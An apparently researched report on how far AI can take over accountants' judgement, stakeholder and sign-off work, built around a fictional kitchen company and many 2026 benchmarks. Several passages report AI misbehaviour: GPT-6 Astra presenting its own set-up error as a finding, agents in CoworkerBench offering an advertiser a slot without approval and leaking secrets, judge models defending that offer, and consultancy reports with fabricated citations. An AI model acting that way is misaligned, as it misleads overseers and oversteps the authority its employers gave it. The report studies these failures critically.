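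Tacit knowledge also seems a poor guide to which occupations are safe from AI. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 work tasks on four traits, including tacit knowledge and how much data exists to learn from. Management, science and engineering occupations had the highest exposure, meaning the estimated share of their work that AI could do or speed up, while maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest. These results suggest that tacit knowledge protects managers less than roofers, but the index rests on a theory of what is difficult for machines and doesn't show that AI can do any of these tasks.

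The lack of a single right answer makes it hard to build a test, but it does not make AI's answers worse than people's. Qualified accountants disagree about reserves, so the standard for an AI system that sets them is to do as well as a qualified accountant.

### How much accountants disagree

In a well-known 1974 experiment, Robert Ashton asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a company's payroll controls in 32 invented cases. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When the same auditors rated the cases again some weeks later, the average correlation with their own earlier ratings was 0.81. In 1976 Edward Joyce asked auditors to plan how much work to do in an audit and found much less agreement, with an average correlation of about 0.37. These studies are old and the profession's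 standards have become more detailed since, so the exact figures may not hold today. But they show how much agreement depends on the question. In the APEX-Accounting test, where the tasks were meant to have one defensible answer, experts who redid some of them almost always matched the reference answers.

An AI system's estimate can be judged by whether it differs from accountants' estimates by no more than those estimates differ from one another. Suppose five accountants set the housebuilder's reserve at $18,000, $22,000, $25,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Any two of them differ by $10,400 on average. If an AI system suggests $28,000, it differs from each accountant by $6,600 on average. In this case, a controller who saw all six figures would have no reason to single out the AI system's.

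One such case proves little, because a figure near the middle of a group will always look good on this measure. Agreement with colleagues also doesn't make an estimate accurate, since all five accountants could be too optimistic about builders. Accountants' errors would partly cancel out across many companies, whereas one AI model used by thousands of companies could bias all their reserves in the same direction.

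Some judgements can also be checked against outcomes. The housebuilder will eventually pay or not, and with a few hundred such debts an employer can compare the losses an accountant or a model predicted with those that occurred. Auditors could be better at judging whether companies will survive. In a 2013 review of research on going-concern reports, mostly about US companies, Elizabeth Carson and colleagues found that 80–90% of companies whose auditors expressed doubt did not fail in the following year, and that 40–50% of those that went bankrupt had received no such warning. An auditor who expresses substantial doubt isn't predicting bankruptcy, so a company's survival doesn't prove the auditor wrong. The missed bankruptcies are harder to excuse, although some companies fail for reasons nobody could have seen in the accounts. Judgements about materiality can't be checked against outcomes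 in this way.

There are still few direct comparisons of AI with accountants on judgement cases. In Digits' comparison, the best models beat outsourced accountants, but the task was sorting transactions into accounts. The closest evidence on estimates comes from *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), in which nine AI models each formed an audit estimate from a case file 48 times. The evidence in the file supported one figure, management had proposed another, and the audit team expected a third. In 371 of the 432 first answers (86%), the model's estimate was at or very near the supported figure. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did so 47 times out of 48, and Qwen3.8 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did so every time. Granite 4.2 30B, a model of similar size, chose each of the three figures 16 times.

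Of the other 61 answers, 59 matched either management's figure or the audit team's expectation, which suggests that when a model went wrong, it usually adopted a number that somebody else already favoured. Auditors worry about the same habit in junior staff. The models gave these answers before anyone pressed them to reconsider.

The test shows that most current models can use the evidence in a complete file to reach an estimate and resist a rival figure from management. It doesn't show how they choose when the evidence supports a range, as it does for the housebuilder, because the people who wrote the cases had decided which figure the evidence supported.

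### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work that depends more on judgement than on looking up rules. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. One task was to analyse a dataset and write a publishable article about it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho said Claude Opus 4.5's draft looked fine on the surface but had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather start again. He gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding at that task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the end of 2028.

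Epoch then built a larger test from its staff's regular work, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got roughly the background a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. The models had nobody to consult or persuade, so any weakness they showed had little to do with stakeholders.

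*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models by the share of items they meet on a rubric that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, both averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may meet the easier items first. They would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

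Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it crammed in too much information despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, while Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart. That supports the claim that some professional experience is tacit, since the model didn't pick up what the examples had in common.

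In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An accountant could make the same mistake with Penrose's materials bill by telling the owner that timber costs had jumped to 38% of sales. The controller suspected the records first, and found the duplicate invoice. When people delegate analysis to AI, someone still needs to question the data in this way, because a wrong explanation can fit the figures.

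Hong and colleagues also removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score therefore understates progress. If tasks leave the test once AI can do them, the score covers only the remaining tasks, and it could stay at 65% while the list of tasks people no longer do grows.

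In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its work. As Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Designing an experiment and setting a reserve take different skills, though, so Epoch's scores don't transfer to accounting.

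### Tax advice

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents on 50 assignments from eight areas of tax practice. The assignments have a median of 30 files each and require finished returns, reviews or advice. Tax experts wrote them, and each went through three layers of expert review. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which is a demanding threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so it has an interest in tests that models fail. The criteria cover calculations and evidence as well as judgement, so the low pass rates alone don't show which of these caused the failures.

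In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her condominium in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Owners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. GPT-6 Astra correctly said that both dates meet this condition. But if the sale were delayed past August 2027, Anna would no longer qualify. Astra mentioned this in none of its five attempts, while Opus 5.5 mentioned it in all five.

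In another assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, and it might owe tax in any of them. Nobody asks the agent about those states. A good adviser would read the log and raise the issue, which takes expertise but no negotiation.

Opus 5.5 made a different mistake with a separating couple who wanted to divide their retirement accounts. It assumed they weren't legally married, told them so, and based its recommendation on that without checking. The same model reliably spotted Anna's deadline, so an employer can't infer from one good judgement that the next will be good.

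### Which judgements are within reach

Many in the profession would keep the final decision with a person in any case. *AI in accountancy* (Herman, 2026) previews a study by ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, which followed four people's use of AI at a medium-sized practice for six months. It concludes that a person should keep the leading role whenever accountants use AI to reach a judgement. ICAS warns that accountants may lose their scepticism or rely too heavily on the structure of an AI's answer. Those are good reasons to be cautious about how people use AI, but watching accountants work with a tool can't establish whether the tool's judgement is worse than theirs. Part of the case for keeping a person in the leading role is about responsibility, which is a matter of sign-off rather than technical judgement.

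*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a more detailed division of work for going-concern assessments. The model extracts evidence about loan conditions and forecasts, and uses calculation tools to run the ratios and stress tests. The auditor decides which evidence is relevant and whether management's assumptions are realistic, and issues the opinion. The model also argues against the auditor's opinion, so that the auditor doesn't settle on one view too early. The paper offers a proposal and a worked example, so it doesn't show that AI would do the auditor's share badly.

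The evidence suggests that AI can do more of the work on estimates than that division allows. When the file was complete, the question was stated and the evidence pointed to a figure, eight of the nine models in the audit study found that figure in 92% of their first answers. Under those conditions, AI can probably handle reserves for ordinary customers, the useful life of a van and the electricity accrual. The housebuilder's reserve is more doubtful. A model can certainly produce a defensible figure, but to know whether its figures are as good as a controller's, an employer would have to compare them with the eventual losses over many such cases.

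AI should also be able to apply a materiality policy, since this is mostly arithmetic. Noticing that an $11,000 error would hide a breached loan condition is more like noticing Anna's deadline, which one leading model did every time and another never did. In a going-concern assessment, AI can calculate when the company would run out of cash under each forecast. Deciding whether to believe a forecast requires the kind of doubt that GPT-6 Astra lacked when it mistook its own set-up error for a discovery. AI's abilities are less certain for materiality and going-concern opinions than for estimates, because neither has been tested as directly.

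## Scoping and getting past blockers

Most of the judgement cases so far began with a stated question and a file of material, but at work somebody has to produce both. Scoping means agreeing with stakeholders on what the work is, what standard it must meet and when it is due. A blocker is something outside the worker's control that stops progress, such as a missing document or a refused approval.

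Tests of AI usually leave this work to people. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) built its test from 33 projects in banking, consulting and law. Professionals took roles such as partner and analyst, and one of them played the customer. Over five to ten days they exchanged emails, scoped the deliverables and produced them, and then they wrote the tasks for the AI agents. Each task was a single prompt stating the required output, and the project folder held every file needed, so the scoping was done before the agents started. The same team surveyed 227 professionals, who said that core activities took up 47% of their time. The rest went on communication, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time, and the survey doesn't show how much of that was stakeholder work.

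Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, separate technical from organisational difficulty, a distinction close to the one between well-defined tasks and stakeholder work. Organisational difficulty comes from having to obtain the objective, the inputs and the authority to act from other people, and technical difficulty is what remains once someone has supplied them. The researchers used an AI model to classify 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 23% claimed to include any organisational difficulty. The share rose from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. APEX-Accounting has the same gap, since Kern and colleagues say it leaves out clarification.

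### A held-up close

In June the controller of Penrose Kitchens goes on leave, and the company hires an outside accountant to close the month. The owner's only instruction is "get June done for the bank". *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps in such instructions into goal, constraint, input and context, and this one has all four. The bank might want a single profit figure or a full set of statements. Nobody has told the accountant how large a difference she may ignore, which of two stock counts is right, or why the bank wants the accounts now. A ten-minute call settles most of this. The owner wants a balance sheet and profit statement by noon on Friday, based on the later stock count, with no explanation needed for differences under $200, but she doesn't mention that she is about to ask the bank for a larger loan.

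On Tuesday the accountant finds a problem with a June sale. Penrose delivered twelve display kitchens to a showroom late that month and invoiced it for $84,000. The signed order requires the showroom to pay within 60 days, but its buyer mentions "what we agreed about unsold sets" in an email. If the showroom pays only for the kitchens it sells and can return the others, the kitchens are on consignment. Under US accounting standards, Penrose could not then record a sale until the showroom sells them. The kitchens cost $58,000 to make, so removing the sale would lower June's result by $26,000, from a $12,000 profit to a $14,000 loss.

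The sales manager made the agreement by phone and ignores two emails about it. His commission for June depends on the sale. The owner says the kitchens should count because they have left the building. On Thursday the bank's loan officer sends everyone a reminder about Friday.

Getting past this blocker involves five kinds of work, and a person may have several advantages over an agent in each:

| Part of the work | What a person may have that an agent lacks | Skill |
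|---|---|---|
| Noticing the gap | Access to the emails | Seeing that "unsold sets" could mean there was no sale |
| Knowing whom to ask | Private information about who deals with the showroom | Working out who could know the terms |
| Getting an answer | A continuing relationship, and permission to contact the showroom | Asking a question that is hard to dodge |
| Settling conflicting wishes | Authority to refuse an entry, and private information about the loan | Finding a proposal that people will accept |
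| Going ahead without an answer | Authority to send provisional accounts | Choosing the assumption that does least harm |

Only the last column lists limits of the model's ability. Penrose could give an agent a mailbox, a list of who handles each customer and written permission to send provisional accounts. A continuing relationship would be harder to provide, because the agent would need to remember its dealings with the sales manager for months, and he would have to expect consequences for ignoring it.

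### Noticing the gap

The order is signed, the delivery note matches it and the entry balances, so anyone who saw only the accounting system would record the sale. But an agent with access to the emails may not read them, and two models in the revised APEX-Agents test rarely did.

An agent given an incomplete request can ask a question, proceed on a stated assumption, or carry on as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into these three categories. The third would be the worst for Penrose, because the accounts would look finished despite the missing information.

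*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for their software tools, and models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with one reward for knowing when to ask and another for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely.

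Pu and colleagues measured how much it helps AI agents to ask the user for missing information. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from the instructions for tasks in three existing tests. Leading models of late 2025 could complete or mostly complete the original tasks. The agents attempted the incomplete versions with and without a tool for questioning the user. Another AI model played the user, with access to the original instructions, and answered only questions about the deleted details.

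One hundred of these versions involved finding and using the right online software tools. With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every original task in at least one of three attempts. With details missing, it completed 47%, and when it could ask questions, it completed 78%. It asked in 73% of its runs. GPT-5.2 asked in 97%, and its completion rate rose from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its runs on these tasks and never on a set of software repairs. Vague wording was sometimes more harmful than a deletion, because agents would confidently pick a meaning for a phrase like "the file".

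How often the agents asked questions also depended on what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the instructions described the user as a supervisor waiting to help. When they described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 and lost about a third of the improvement from asking questions. So an owner who tells an agent not to bother her will get more guesses, and some of them will be wrong.

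Several newer versions of these models have since come out, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The set-up also tested only skill, because the agent had one person to ask, who knew the answer and always gave it. At Penrose, asking the owner about the showroom wouldn't get an answer, because she wasn't on the call. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, treats a question as useful only if its answer affects the result and the person asked is able to give it.

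### Finding the right person and getting an answer

Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested how AI agents perform when the tools and information they need are spread among several people. They used 18 customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, in three arrangements. In the first, the agent had all the company's software tools. In the second, it had to send every request to a single colleague who had them all. In the third, six simulated colleagues each had some of the tools and information, and the agent didn't know who had what. The tasks and the test of success were the same in all three. Four OpenAI models attempted each task three times in each arrangement.

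On average, the four models succeeded 83% of the time with direct access to the information, 74% when they had to go through one colleague, and 45% with six colleagues. Between one colleague and six, the success rate of the oldest model, GPT-5.2, fell 63 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell 11, which could be chance in such a small test. In 72 of the 118 failed runs with six colleagues, the agent approached the person who held a missing piece of information but never obtained it. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the simulated colleague answered badly.

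The six colleagues also never referred the agent to anyone else, as real colleagues often do. A directory or a helpful receptionist would have made the work easier. So the drop to 45% reflects both the models' skill and an unusually unhelpful company.

Penrose's accountant knows whom to ask, but the sales manager has a reason not to answer. The controller, who has worked with him for years, could wait by his van or remind him that she approves his expenses. The outside accountant is also human but has less influence over him. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano makes this kind of persuasion part of his case for "messy" jobs. He argues that AI might do most of an engineering manager's separate tasks but couldn't walk the factory floor and talk a colleague into redesigning production. An agent can still write, phone and follow up every hour. If Penrose allowed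 it to contact customers, it could also ask the showroom's buyer to confirm the terms, much as the external auditor writes to customers about what they owe.

Mercor's *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of work among colleagues. It puts agents into 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations. The agent starts with a mailbox, a folder containing the firm's handbook, and whatever its predecessor left unfinished. An AI model plays 482 colleagues with their own roles, authority and aims, and deadlines pass on a simulated clock. The technical work is deliberately easy. The test checks 566 things that the agent has to do or refrain from doing, and the agent passes a day only if it meets every check for that day.

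The best of eleven models, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of the test's days on a single attempt and 84.0% in at least one of three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work and 69.7% of the checks that depended on relationships with other people. In 274 of the failed checks, the agent relied on a summary or an assumption instead of asking the person who knew. The test included only days that at least one of four models had failed during development, so ordinary days would probably be easier.

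Models are improving quickly at this work. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed 20.3% of the same days, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. It is too strong to say that AI cannot do stakeholder work, if that means dealing skillfully with colleagues by email and chat.

Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the agent's job. On the workdays that allow a direct comparison, the professionals met 69% of the technical checks, 53% of the checks that depended on other people, and 56% of those about discretion and fairness. The eleven models averaged 95%, 74% and 57%. The comparison favours the models, because the professionals worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, in a company they had never seen. Still, without a history with their colleagues or knowledge of the firm, experienced people did no better than agents at the social part of the work. Some of an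 employee's skill at getting answers therefore seems to come from staying at one company.

That is hard to reproduce in a simulated company. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes TheAgentCompany, an earlier test with simulated colleagues at a software firm. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the environment, with no record of past operations, and every employee can see the same information. CoworkerBench has more detailed simulated colleagues, but each test still lasts one day and the agent starts with no memory. The simulated colleagues may also be more patient than real ones. Neither test shows how an agent would fare with a sales manager it had dealt with for a year.

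### Conflicting wishes

The owner wants the profit in June, the bank wants accounts it can rely on, and the sales manager wants his commission. The accounting rule isn't negotiable, since goods on consignment are not sales, but the accountant can negotiate over the deadline, the notes to the accounts and what the owner tells the bank. She learns about the larger loan only when the owner loses patience on the phone. She can then make the better argument that reversing the sale in July would damage the loan application more than a poor June would. An AI agent could make the same argument if somebody told it about the loan.

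*Harder Than the Task* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the influence that comes partly from knowing more than others. The owner has formal authority over what Penrose sends to the bank. The accountant has some real authority because she is the only one who understands consignment. An agent with the same knowledge could have as much influence over a willing owner, but it would still need the right to refuse an entry the owner insisted on.

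One CoworkerBench day closely resembles the Penrose case. The agent is a financial analyst who owes the finance chief a board presentation by 4 p.m. The marketing chief outranks the analyst but has no right to direct the work. Before she writes to the chief executive at 10, she wants the analyst to say that the company dashboard's figure for the cost of winning each customer, $1,840, is wrong. The colleague who knows how the company calculates the figure is in a meeting until 11. He then explains that it is correct and includes more kinds of cost. An agent fails the test if it replies "Most likely yes" when the marketing chief presses at 9:45.

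Across all the models, agents gave in to pressure from someone without authority in 271 failed checks, and in 243 they promised something that needed another person's approval. On one day, GPT-6.2 Astra played a television scheduler who had to move a programme, and in two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to one. Agents did worst on discretion, where they most often gave a secret away while refusing to share it. An agent explaining to Penrose's loan officer why the accounts are late could easily make that mistake by hinting that the sales manager was hiding something. Letting the models reason for longer cut failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

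A second AI model wouldn't necessarily catch these errors. When five models read transcripts of the workdays and judged whether the agent had handled each day well, four of them each objected to only 22–38% of the failed days. The models approved of the agent's conduct in all 30 readings of the days with the unapproved airtime offer, and in 19 of them they described the offer and defended it. But when given the detailed checks, GPT-6.2 Astra agreed with the benchmark's grader on 178 of 180 verdicts. Models can apply a company's rules about who decides what, but the company has to write them down first.

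### Going ahead without an answer

On Friday morning the sales manager still hasn't replied. Pu and colleagues argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. In its simplest form, with an answer that would settle the matter, that means asking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the working assumption is wrong, L is the cost of being wrong and c is the cost of asking. For June's electricity estimate, a 30% chance of a correction that costs $20 doesn't justify a $15 phone call. For the showroom contract, suppose there is a 40% chance that the kitchens are on consignment and that sending the bank a false profit would cost Penrose $10,000 in lost confidence and extra work. The expected loss is $4,000, which justifies a lot of phone calls.

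Once asking has failed, the accountant has to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If she leaves out a genuine sale, Penrose can correct the accounts in July for perhaps $1,000. With the same 40% chance of consignment, the expected cost is $600 for leaving the sale out and $4,000 for including it. She should include it only if she is more than about 91% sure that it is genuine. She reports the $14,000 loss, marks the accounts as provisional and adds a note that they exclude $84,000 of kitchens until Penrose confirms the terms. The owner reluctantly lets her send them.

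An agent can do this arithmetic, but the inputs are hard to estimate, and it also has to stop waiting at the right moment. In CoworkerBench, agents waited past a deadline they knew about in 573 failed checks. In 154, they asked the right person but acted within minutes without waiting for the reply. Slow computing didn't cause the missed deadlines, because each step took the same simulated time for every model. More reasoning roughly halved the failures in which the agent wasn't active when it was needed, from 4.5 to 2.2 per hundred checks, so being available on time seems easier to improve than restraint. Even at the right moment, the agent needs permission to send provisional accounts. Penrose could give it in advance with a rule such as "leave out any sale whose terms are unconfirmed and say so".

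### Redesigning the work

A firm could also object that it doesn't need an agent with all these skills, because it can arrange its work to create fewer blockers. Penrose could use a payment card that stops working until the employee uploads a receipt, which would have dealt with the workshop manager's $575 purchase. Freelance fitters could log their days in an app that feeds the ledger. An agent could chase late invoices. The company could refuse to deliver goods until the sales manager had recorded the terms, and pay commission only on sales with complete records. If the bank could read the ledger directly, it might not need the accounts by Friday.

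Organisation theory supports this objection. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres and colleagues list ways organisations coordinate work, including rules set in advance, information systems and procedures for escalating problems. Rules and hierarchy suit predictable work, while uncertain work needs better information systems and more direct contact between departments. Hsu and Lu's experiment also supports the objection, since the agents succeeded far more often when they had the tools themselves. Giving an agent direct access can be easier than teaching it to get what it needs from colleagues.

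Redesign can turn stakeholder work into well-defined tasks. If every contract has a field recording whether the customer can return unsold goods, an agent can tell a sale from consignment by reading that field. The amount of stakeholder work in a job therefore depends partly on how well the employer keeps its records, and could differ greatly between two companies with the same accounting needs.

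However, the blockers that redesign removes are probably the quick ones. Suppose Penrose has twelve blockers in a month. Nine are missing receipts, late invoices and unlogged days that take 20 minutes each, and three are disputes like the one over the showroom contract that take three hours each. Removing the nine would cut the number of blockers by three quarters but save only three of the twelve hours spent on blockers.

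The redesign also needs agreement from people who may lose by it. The sales manager will oppose a rule that delays his commission. Garicano expects internal politics, fear and old business models to slow such changes. His example is law firms that charge by the hour, which would earn less from faster work. An outside accountant can recommend a new system to her clients but can't impose one, and each client keeps its records differently.

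Even if Penrose adopts all of it, someone will still have to deal with promises that people choose not to record. If the sales manager offers the showroom different terms by phone and leaves them off the form, the accountant will again first notice from a stray line in an email.

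## Trust, responsibility and sign-off

On Friday the bank's loan officer receives Penrose's provisional accounts, with a $14,000 loss for June and a note about $84,000 of kitchens. He can't count the stock or read the showroom's emails, so he has to trust the people who sent them. A common argument holds that clients will keep needing accountants because of trust, but the word covers four different things:

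1. Confidence is the belief that the work is right.
2. Recourse means that if the work is wrong, there is somebody to sue, or somebody a professional body can strike off.
3. A licensed signatory is a person or firm whose signature the law requires.
4. Preference is a client's wish to deal with a human being.

Legal responsibility, confidence in the work and a good personal relationship can each exist without the others. A bank may require an audit by a licensed firm even if it has little confidence in the firm's work. People trust pocket calculators, which can't be held legally responsible for errors. A business owner may enjoy an adviser's company even if the adviser's forecasts are usually wrong.

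### Who may sign

The rules are strictest for audits. US state laws let only licensed accountants and their firms issue an audit opinion, even on a small private company like Penrose. For a listed company, the accountant signs in the firm's name, and the firm must register with the audit regulator created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires an individual, the senior statutory auditor, to sign in his or her own name on the firm's behalf. Signing does not add to that person's civil liability under the Act, so a client would usually sue a party other than the signer. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a human chartered accountant can certify a company's accounts in India, however much of the work AI has done.

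Tax returns have looser rules. An officer of Penrose must sign the company's US return under penalty of perjury. If the company pays someone to prepare it, the person mainly responsible for its accuracy must sign too. That person needs an identification number but no federal licence. The Internal Revenue Service tried to make preparers pass an exam, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency had no power to do so. A few states set their own requirements. A preparer who takes an unreasonable position can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is larger. If the owner prepared the return herself with software, her signature would be enough.

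Nobody has to sign advice on whether Penrose can afford two more fitters, and nobody needs a licence to give it.

| | Audit opinion | Tax return | Advice on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The bank believes the auditor would have found a large error | The owner believes the return follows tax law | The owner believes the forecast |
| Recourse | Penrose, and in many states the bank, can sue the firm; the state can withdraw its licence | The tax authority can fine the preparer; the owner can sue | The owner can sue for negligence or find another adviser |
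| Licensed signatory | Required | An officer of Penrose must sign, but no licensed professional has to | None |
| Preference | Probably weak, since the bank may never meet the auditor | Varies with the client | Often strong |

O'Dowd and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expect accountants to do more advisory work, but no licensing rule stops an AI company from selling advice. If people keep that work, it will be because clients have more confidence in a person's advice, want recourse if it is wrong, or prefer dealing with a person.

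### Garicano's argument about authority

Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that organisations need people in authority for reasons that have little to do with who is cleverest. He starts with the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that buyers can't inspect information before they buy it, because once they have seen it they already have it. The people who hold the information also have reasons to distort it, and better contracts don't solve this. Buyers have to rely on trust, which they can't buy. Garicano defines this trust as an expectation that the other party will lose reputation by cheating, and will still be around to suffer that loss. In this report's terms, such trust is a form of recourse, which differs from confidence in the other party's competence.

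Garicano next draws on Oliver Hart and John Moore, who studied what happens when a contract leaves something open. His example is a building contract that sets a March deadline but has no rule for when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody has to hold what Hart and Moore called residual decision rights, the authority to settle matters that nobody specified in advance. At Penrose, somebody would need that authority if a customer postponed her kitchen by three months and the contract didn't cover storage costs.

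Garicano thinks the person who decides needs three things that AI lacks: colleagues' private knowledge, exposure to consequences, and legitimacy. Colleagues share this knowledge only with people they trust, because sharing it weakens their bargaining position. When a product launch by the speaker company Sonos failed, he writes, the chief executive lost his job and the company moved on. People accept decisions they dislike if the process looks fair and the decider is answerable for the result. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he added that people who can't judge an outcome judge the process instead. He grants that AI could in principle gain this standing, but says the company registries, licensing bodies and courts that support human managers took centuries to build.

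These are good reasons for a person to hold the right to decide, but they don't show how many people must hold it or how often they must use it. In Hart and Moore's theory, the right goes with owning the assets, and owners often delegate. Penrose's owner could let an agent settle storage disputes of up to $500 and allow customers to appeal to her. She would keep the residual right and use it perhaps twice a year.

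Tennis has made a similar change. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced around 300 line judges with an electronic system that calls balls in or out. Some players complained, but they played to its calls. In one match an operator had switched off part of the system by mistake, so it missed a ball that landed out, and the umpire had the point replayed. The tournament didn't need the line judges, but it still needed somebody with the authority to deal with an unforeseen problem.

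Employers may also leave decisions with people to encourage effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision to either an AI system or an employee. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employee has to work to find out what each option is worth, and has more reason to do so if the decision is his. When the employer needs that effort, she is more likely to give him the authority. In Penrose's case, a site supervisor who chooses his own freelancers will probably take more trouble to learn which ones turn up on time. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often employers face the trade-off. But unlike Garicano's point about consequences, it would still hold if courts and insurers could deal with AI perfectly well.

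### Firms that answered for AI errors

Garicano points out that an AI agent can't pay damages, but clients mostly seek damages from firms, which can pay for an AI system's mistakes as they pay for an employee's.

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on welfare that it had commissioned from Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm about the report, which contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist (Newsday, 2025). Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and maintained that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). It refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000,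 according to CFO Dive.

Because its contract was with Deloitte, the department got part of its fee back without having to show whether a particular employee or the model was at fault. But the refund came only because an outside academic read the report closely enough to notice the problem. When a similar problem came to light in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada, *Fortune* could find no public information about a refund. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found fabricated citations in reports on AI and electric vehicles published by PwC, another of the big four (Umesh, 2026, *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*).

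Errors from companies' own finance departments also reach outsiders. O'Bannon (2026), in *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, reported a survey in which a quarter of executives admitted that this had happened with AI errors in their financial reporting. The true share could be higher, because executives can only admit to errors they know about.

Garicano could reply that a refund hurts less than being struck off, and that a partner who might lose her licence checks more carefully than a firm that might lose 22% of a fee. That is probably true, but firms can face severe penalties too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when a US court convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice over its audits of Enron. It gave up its licences and had almost disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.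 Personal penalties also exist partly because people have personal temptations. Penrose's sales manager hid the showroom's terms to protect his commission, a motive an AI agent doesn't have. The company that supplies the agent does have interests, so it should face the penalties.

Insurers can put a price on this risk, as they do for accountants. Suppose a company sells AI-prepared accounts to 1,000 small businesses, and each client has a 0.5% chance each year of a $60,000 loss that the company must make good. The expected cost per client is

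0.005 × $60,000 = $300

With about five claims a year, an insurer could charge a little more than $300 a client. This works well only if the errors are independent. If every client uses the same model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims costing $60 million in one year, even though the long-run average is still $300 a client. Insurers already disagree about how to respond. In 2025 Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform badly, while several large US insurers asked regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI claims.

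### AI prescriptions in Utah

Licensing rules can change too. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the patient answers a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

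Physicians' involvement decreases over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

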